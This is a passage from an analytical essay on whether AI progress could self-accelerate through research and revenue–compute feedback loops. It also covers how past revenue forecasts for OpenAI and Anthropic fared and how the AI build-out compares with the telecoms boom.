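| Research four times as productive; capability caused half | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Only people's own work four times as productive; capability caused all | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 1.04 |
| Only people's own work four times as productive; capability caused half | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

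The figures in the table are based on the following assumptions. Revenue triples each year while ECI scores rise by 14 points. The return to research is 1, and compute makes up two thirds of research effort. Companies spend a constant share of revenue on compute, chip prices stay the same, and new chips arrive without delay. Extra revenue does not improve training data.

With the fourfold estimate, neither loop's strength exceeds one on its own, but their combined strength does. If better models caused only half of revenue growth, the two loops' strengths would sum to about 0.8. Adding the route connecting them would bring the total almost exactly to one, which is too close to tell whether progress would accelerate.

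The totals are probably too high, because a slope of 6.5 predicts faster growth in ECI scores than has been observed. A slope of 5.2 would match the observed growth and lower every number in the table by a fifth, leaving only the first case above one. That case relies on a survey result that Cunningham and colleagues themselves doubt, and it assumes that diffusion contributed nothing to revenue growth. The combined gain is therefore probably somewhat below one, at least for models up to mid-2026, but a modest strengthening of either loop could raise it above one.

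The research loop matters even if its gain stays well below one, because it amplifies the effect of compute. When a company buys more compute, it gets a better model, which helps researchers improve the next one. With a research gain of 0.56, the eventual improvement is 2.3 times what the extra compute would bring alone. This raises a revenue–compute gain of 0.51 to 1.16, even without the connecting route.

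### Speed, bottlenecks and visibility

The loops also differ in how quickly they work and in how much outsiders can see of them:

| | Research loop | Revenue–compute loop |
|---|---|---|
| Main delay | About three months to train a new model | Almost none for rented chips, but years for new data centres and chip factories |
| Likely bottlenecks | Experimental compute, human review, choosing what to try | Customers' budgets, competition, chip supply |
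| Public evidence | Mostly what companies choose to release | Revenue, prices, company accounts, satellite images |

Human review has become the slowest step in Anthropic's coding as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If writing code takes half of a project's time and checking it takes the other half, making the writing instant would only double the project's speed. AI could eventually do the checking too, but the company would then have to trust the result.

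As long as the research loop's gain is below one, it cannot sustain acceleration by itself, however fast it runs. It quickly amplifies the effect of the compute a company already has, and then the company has to wait for more compute. If the gain rose above one, progress could accelerate within months, before new revenue had paid for a data centre.

Outsiders might find it hard to tell that this had happened. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called a speed-up of more than a factor of two plausible. One of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET,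 a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

### Research ability without commercial value, and the reverse

AI could become much better at AI research without becoming much more useful to most customers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which create value across the economy. An agent trying to speed up training software can measure the running time after each change and keep the changes that reduce it. A manager deciding how to handle a difficult employee has no such test and may not see clear results for months.

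Training and testing on easily checked tasks could therefore make AI very good at optimising algorithms while it improved slowly at other work. Algorithmic progress might still accelerate, but customers would have little reason to pay more. In the table, the values for the revenue–compute loop and the connecting route would both drop to zero, leaving a total of at most 0.56. For progress to accelerate in algorithms alone, the research loop would then have to be much stronger than today's, or investors would have to keep paying for compute without much growth in revenue.

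There are some signs of such a split. METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic applies to well-specified tasks, and in the autumn of 2026 AI companies' revenue growth slowed while ECI scores reached new records. Progress is uneven even among easily tested skills. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics on release but scored below Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. But the slower revenue growth could also come from price cuts or customers' budgets. Narrow progress can also spread, for example if AI finds a training method that lets models learn unfamiliar jobs from far fewer examples.

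Conversely, AI could become more valuable to customers without becoming a better researcher. A phone agent that understands more accents and makes fewer mistakes with refunds could earn a lot of money but would not help anyone design a better training run. Its revenue would still pay for experiments by human researchers. With no research loop, the total in the first row of the table would be 0.85, which is enough for fast growth but not for self-sustaining acceleration.

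### Will research or compute set the pace?

Some observers expect the research loop to dominate within about a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates that a simple extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human help, less than a year away. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI also seems to be getting better at choosing what to try. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

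This extrapolation depends on AI continuing to find improvements as the easy ones run out. In a METR experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, AI agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People could keep making progress at a cost of about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. Millions of AI researchers might also get in each other's way. Phil Trammell argues in a report for Epoch AI that the difficulty of dividing up research and combining the results could limit progress even after AI has automated research.

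Full automation would not guarantee acceleration either. Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that software research could then accelerate without better or more chips. The loop speeds up only if each doubling of research work doubles the efficiency of AI software more than once. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

Others think compute will continue to determine how fast AI improves. The most valuable past algorithms needed large experiments, and Google DeepMind partly credited compute for its strongest results. If they are right, AI researchers will mostly make better use of each new data centre, and their progress will slow when growth in the chip supply slows.

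But companies could always count on getting more compute, which may be why they found algorithms that need a lot of it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers who were short of chips would look instead for algorithms that work well in small training runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which had limited access to advanced chips, trained its V3 model with less than a tenth of the chip time that Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. According to Josephson, though, DeepSeek's most important improvements also work best at large scale.

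Anthropic's recent acceleration does not show which loop matters more. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Anthropic's spending on all compute rose almost fivefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and much of it went on experiments and AI researchers. A better test may be possible once the leading companies can no longer increase their share of the world's chips. If their models keep improving at the same pace while their compute grows more slowly, that would be strong evidence that the research loop has become the main driver of progress.

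## Forecasts and the growth records of earlier companies

How fast compute can grow before full automation depends largely on how long AI revenue keeps rising at its recent pace. Other companies' histories show how long very fast growth usually lasts, and earlier forecasts of AI revenue show how hard it is to predict when such growth will end.

### From $10 billion to $100 billion

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws for both its AI models*, Epoch AI found in 2025 that only seven US companies in the past fifty years had grown their yearly revenue from $10 billion to $100 billion within ten years. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, and Google took ten.

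Seven years means growth of only about 1.4-fold a year. If AI revenue slowed to that pace and a company spent a fixed share of it on chips, which improve by 30% a year, it could buy about 1.8 times as much new compute each year as the year before. If its total compute grew at the same rate, that would add about 4 ECI points a year, compared with 9 at fourfold growth.

A company that grows fast while small may not keep growing as fast later. Google's revenue rose from about $400 million in 2002 to $6 billion in 2005, according to Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026). That is about 2.5-fold a year, but as Google's revenue grew from $10 billion to $100 billion, it averaged only about 1.3-fold a year.

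Anthropic is growing much faster than any of the seven. Its run rate reached $81 billion at the end of October 2026 (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). If the run rate stays there for the rest of the year, Anthropic's 2026 revenue will be about $53 billion, up from $4.6 billion in 2025. It could then pass $100 billion in 2027, one year after its first year above $10 billion, without doubling its revenue.

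OpenAI is also ahead of the record, but by less. Its quarterly revenue and run rates suggest roughly $35 billion for 2026, up from $13 billion in 2025. Even if growth then slowed sharply to 30% a year, OpenAI would reach $100 billion in 2030, five years after first passing $10 billion. Tesla and Meta each took two years longer.

Seven companies are a small sample, and Epoch AI chose them because they succeeded. Moderna and Cheniere Energy also grew quickly to $10 billion but have yet to pass $40 billion. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) finds that the time needed to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion fell from 28 years for Microsoft to six for ByteDance, and projects four for OpenAI. But all the earlier companies on its list reached $100 billion, so the list, like Epoch AI's, can't show how often fast-growing companies fall short.

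### One surge after another

According to You and Bye, AI revenue may be a stack of S-curves, one from ChatGPT and another from coding agents, each levelling off as the product runs out of new customers. The next S-curve could come from models that undertake large projects or automate white-collar work outside programming. Without a new surge, revenue growth might slow from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50% a year, and finally to the 20–30% of mature technology companies.

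For revenue to triple every year, each new surge would have to be much bigger than the last. ChatGPT came out about three years before coding agents took off. If surges keep coming every three years, each would have to add 26 times as much revenue as all the earlier ones combined. With revenue at $130 billion, the next surge would have to add $3.4 trillion.

The start of a new surge can go unnoticed for a while. In an invented example, coding agents earn $100 billion a year, half their eventual peak. A new product earns only $2 billion a year but could eventually earn $2 trillion. Either would grow tenfold a year if its revenue had no ceiling.

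| Time | Coding agents only | Yearly growth | With the new product | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 billion | | $102 billion | |
| 1 year | $182 billion | 1.8× | $202 billion | 2.0× |
| 2 years | $198 billion | 1.1× | $380 billion | 1.9× |
| 3 years | $200 billion | 1.0× | $1,200 billion | 3.2× |

After a year, the two paths still look much alike. Growth slowed in autumn 2026, as the S-curve argument predicts, but that doesn't show whether another surge is coming. Growth was also uneven. By Ehsan's calculation, Anthropic's run rate rose by about 9% over August and September combined, then by 14% in October alone. Anthropic bases most of its run rate on 28 days of usage, so one good month is weak evidence of a new surge.

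The argument is easy to defend after the fact, because someone can always find a new product to explain a period of fast growth. It would be hard to defend if combined revenue tripled in both 2027 and 2028 while programming kept its present share of spending and no new kind of product brought in most of the growth. It would also be hard to defend if revenue from old model versions kept rising for years, but the OpenRouter sales data show no sign of that so far.

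### How the forecasts turned out

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people. Their median forecast for the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of that year was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The survey's median was too low even though half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

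About half of the error came from an outdated starting point. The survey gave the companies' revenue as $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but their actual revenue was about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have meant $22 billion from the correct starting point. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

The same forecasters were roughly right about most benchmark scores, so their mistake was to expect too little revenue from the capabilities they foresaw. Either better models were worth more to customers than the forecasters thought, or customers adopted existing models faster than the forecasters expected.

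Other forecasters made similar mistakes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median answer to *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) was $15.7 billion, though only seven people took part. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she forecast about $17 billion.

Forecasts for later dates have mostly been too low as well. In May 2025 FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expected OpenAI's run rate to be $39 billion in mid-2027, with an 80% chance that it would be between $11 billion and $70 billion. In *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, the leading AI company instead reaches $100 billion by then. FutureSearch argued in *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* that OpenAI could reach $100 billion by that date only if agents brought in two thirds of its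 revenue.

In February 2026 Epoch AI extended Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue growth rates and found that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI around August, at about $43 billion, according to gu-log's *Epoch Data* (2026). The companies themselves were more cautious in their forecasts for the year. Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI* reports that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by early April.

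| Forecast | Made | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | around the start of 2025 | $16 billion for three companies at the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | $100 billion for the leading company by mid-2027 | $81 billion at the end of October 2026 |
| Median forecast for OpenAI | May 2025 | $39 billion in mid-2027 | $40 billion by early August 2026 |
| Cotra | start of 2026 | $110 billion for three companies in December 2026 | about $131 billion for two of them at the end of October |
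| Companies' own forecasts | by February 2026 | growth in 2026 of 2.2× at OpenAI and about 4× at Anthropic | 2.4× by the end of November and 9× by the end of October |
| Date when Anthropic overtakes OpenAI | February 2026 | August 2026, at $43 billion | early April 2026, at $30 billion |

The revenue forecast in *AI 2027* has been fairly accurate so far. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by less than 3% a month to reach $100 billion by mid-2027. But in the scenario, AI also took over much more work than it actually has. Similarly, FutureSearch thought that OpenAI would reach $70 billion only if agents could replace human workers in jobs such as customer service and software engineering. Anthropic passed that figure in September 2026, when most business use of AI still seemed to depend on people being at work, so high revenue required less automation than FutureSearch expected.

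Cotra forecast capability as well as revenue for 2026, expecting the highest ECI score to rise from 154 to 169. By November it had reached 174. Together, the two forecasts implied about 9% more revenue per ECI point, and the actual figure so far is about 8%. Revenue has therefore beaten the forecast because capability rose more than expected, not because each improvement brought in more revenue than expected.

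All these low forecasts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be. Most extended the same few years of revenue from the same two companies, and many of the forecasters read each other's work. If growth stopped, the forecasts could all be too high. A trend line can also work well over a short period. In 2025 Epoch AI used one from August to predict that OpenAI would pass $20 billion by the end of the year, and OpenAI reached about $21 billion.

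The latest miss was an overestimate instead. OpenAI's run rate stalled in the autumn of 2026 and fell short of the company's own target. In late 2025, Altman hinted at $100 billion in revenue by 2027 (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*). To earn that much in 2027, OpenAI would have to almost triple its revenue in a year.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

Even OpenAI expects its revenue growth to slow. In February 2026 it projected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). To get there from about $35 billion in 2026, revenue would have to grow 1.7-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold in 2026.

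Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, from spring 2025, starts from the cost of the computer system that trains a leading model. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would cost $22–28 billion in 2026. If the cost of such systems grew 2.35-fold a year, it would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure borderline plausible, but thinks the 2030 system probably can't be built unless AI has crossed important capability thresholds by then.

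Once spending stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as chips improved, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. It would take until about 2050 to repeat the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028. Cheaper chips would not help much. In the discussion below the essay, Nesov calculates that removing all avoidable profit from the price of a system would save only 2.8 years.

Nesov does not say how much revenue a company would need to pay for these systems, but a rough estimate is about $97 billion a year for the 2028 system and $530 billion a year for the 2030 system, before interest and electricity. This assumes that the company spreads the cost of the system over five years, that the system takes half of its compute spending, and that compute spending is 58% of revenue, as it was at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026.

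The first figure is only a fifth above Anthropic's October run rate, so a $140 billion system no longer looks borderline. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's payment commitments to the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion. That is more than three times the cost of such a system, but the commitments have to cover research and serving customers as well as training. For the 2030 system, Anthropic's revenue would have to rise 6.5-fold, or about 1.6-fold a year for four years. The events of 2026 have weakened Nesov's case for a funding limit in 2028, but they have not ruled out a limit by 2030.

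That much revenue might not require better models. You and Bye think that if the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic passes $300 billion by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if models stop improving at that point. Reaching $300 billion would take growth of about 9% a month from the end of October, slightly faster than the 7% a month in autumn.

Nesov also doubted that reinforcement learning could add much to what a model had learned from text. ECI scores have kept rising since then, which makes a low limit on those gains less likely, although outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from reinforcement learning. The shortage of natural text that he expects is still a few years away. One reply to the essay argues that even if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, AI progress wouldn't obviously slow until 2031 or 2032, partly because companies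 take time to learn how to use much larger training runs.

### The telecoms boom

Some people expected a crash instead of a gradual slowdown. At the start of 2026, Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* called a crash highly likely and compared AI with the dot-com boom, partly because OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about 40 times its annualized revenue. No general crash had come by early December. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, about 19 times its annualized revenue, though OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, Landymore reports.

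The closest parallel to AI construction is probably the telecoms part of that boom. In the late 1990s, companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for the internet traffic they expected. WorldCom, a large American carrier, spread the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or more than twelvefold growth a year. In 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T estimated that traffic was doubling only once a year. After two years, a company that built for the faster rate would have had nearly 40 times the capacity it needed. Better equipment also let each fibre carry far more data, which added to the surplus. Prices collapsed, and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002.

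AI companies also build for customers they don't have yet, and some suppliers help finance their purchases, as happened in telecoms. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent telecoms companies money to buy their products, much as Broadcom now guarantees the debt that pays for Anthropic's chips. Amazon and Alphabet invest in Anthropic, which spends some of the money on their cloud services. Ehsan points out that this makes it hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment. Better algorithms could also let existing chips serve many more customers, as better equipment did for fibre.

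But much of the fibre lay unused for years, whereas AI chips were scarce in 2026 and the price of renting them rose. AI companies had also mostly underestimated their revenue, while telecoms companies had overestimated traffic. There could still be a surplus later, because many of the data centres that companies have ordered won't open for years. If the industry built for revenue to triple each year but revenue grew by only 50% a year, after two years it would have four times as much capacity per dollar of revenue as planned.

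An AI bust would probably leave less lasting infrastructure than the telecoms bust did. Fibre lasts for decades, so later internet companies could use it cheaply. About two thirds of the debt for Anthropic's $50 billion plan paid for chips, which lose most of their value within a few years. Surviving AI companies could rent those chips cheaply in the meantime, and if rents halved, a company that had lost half its revenue could still afford as much compute as before. But it would have to pay for new chips once the old ones became obsolete.
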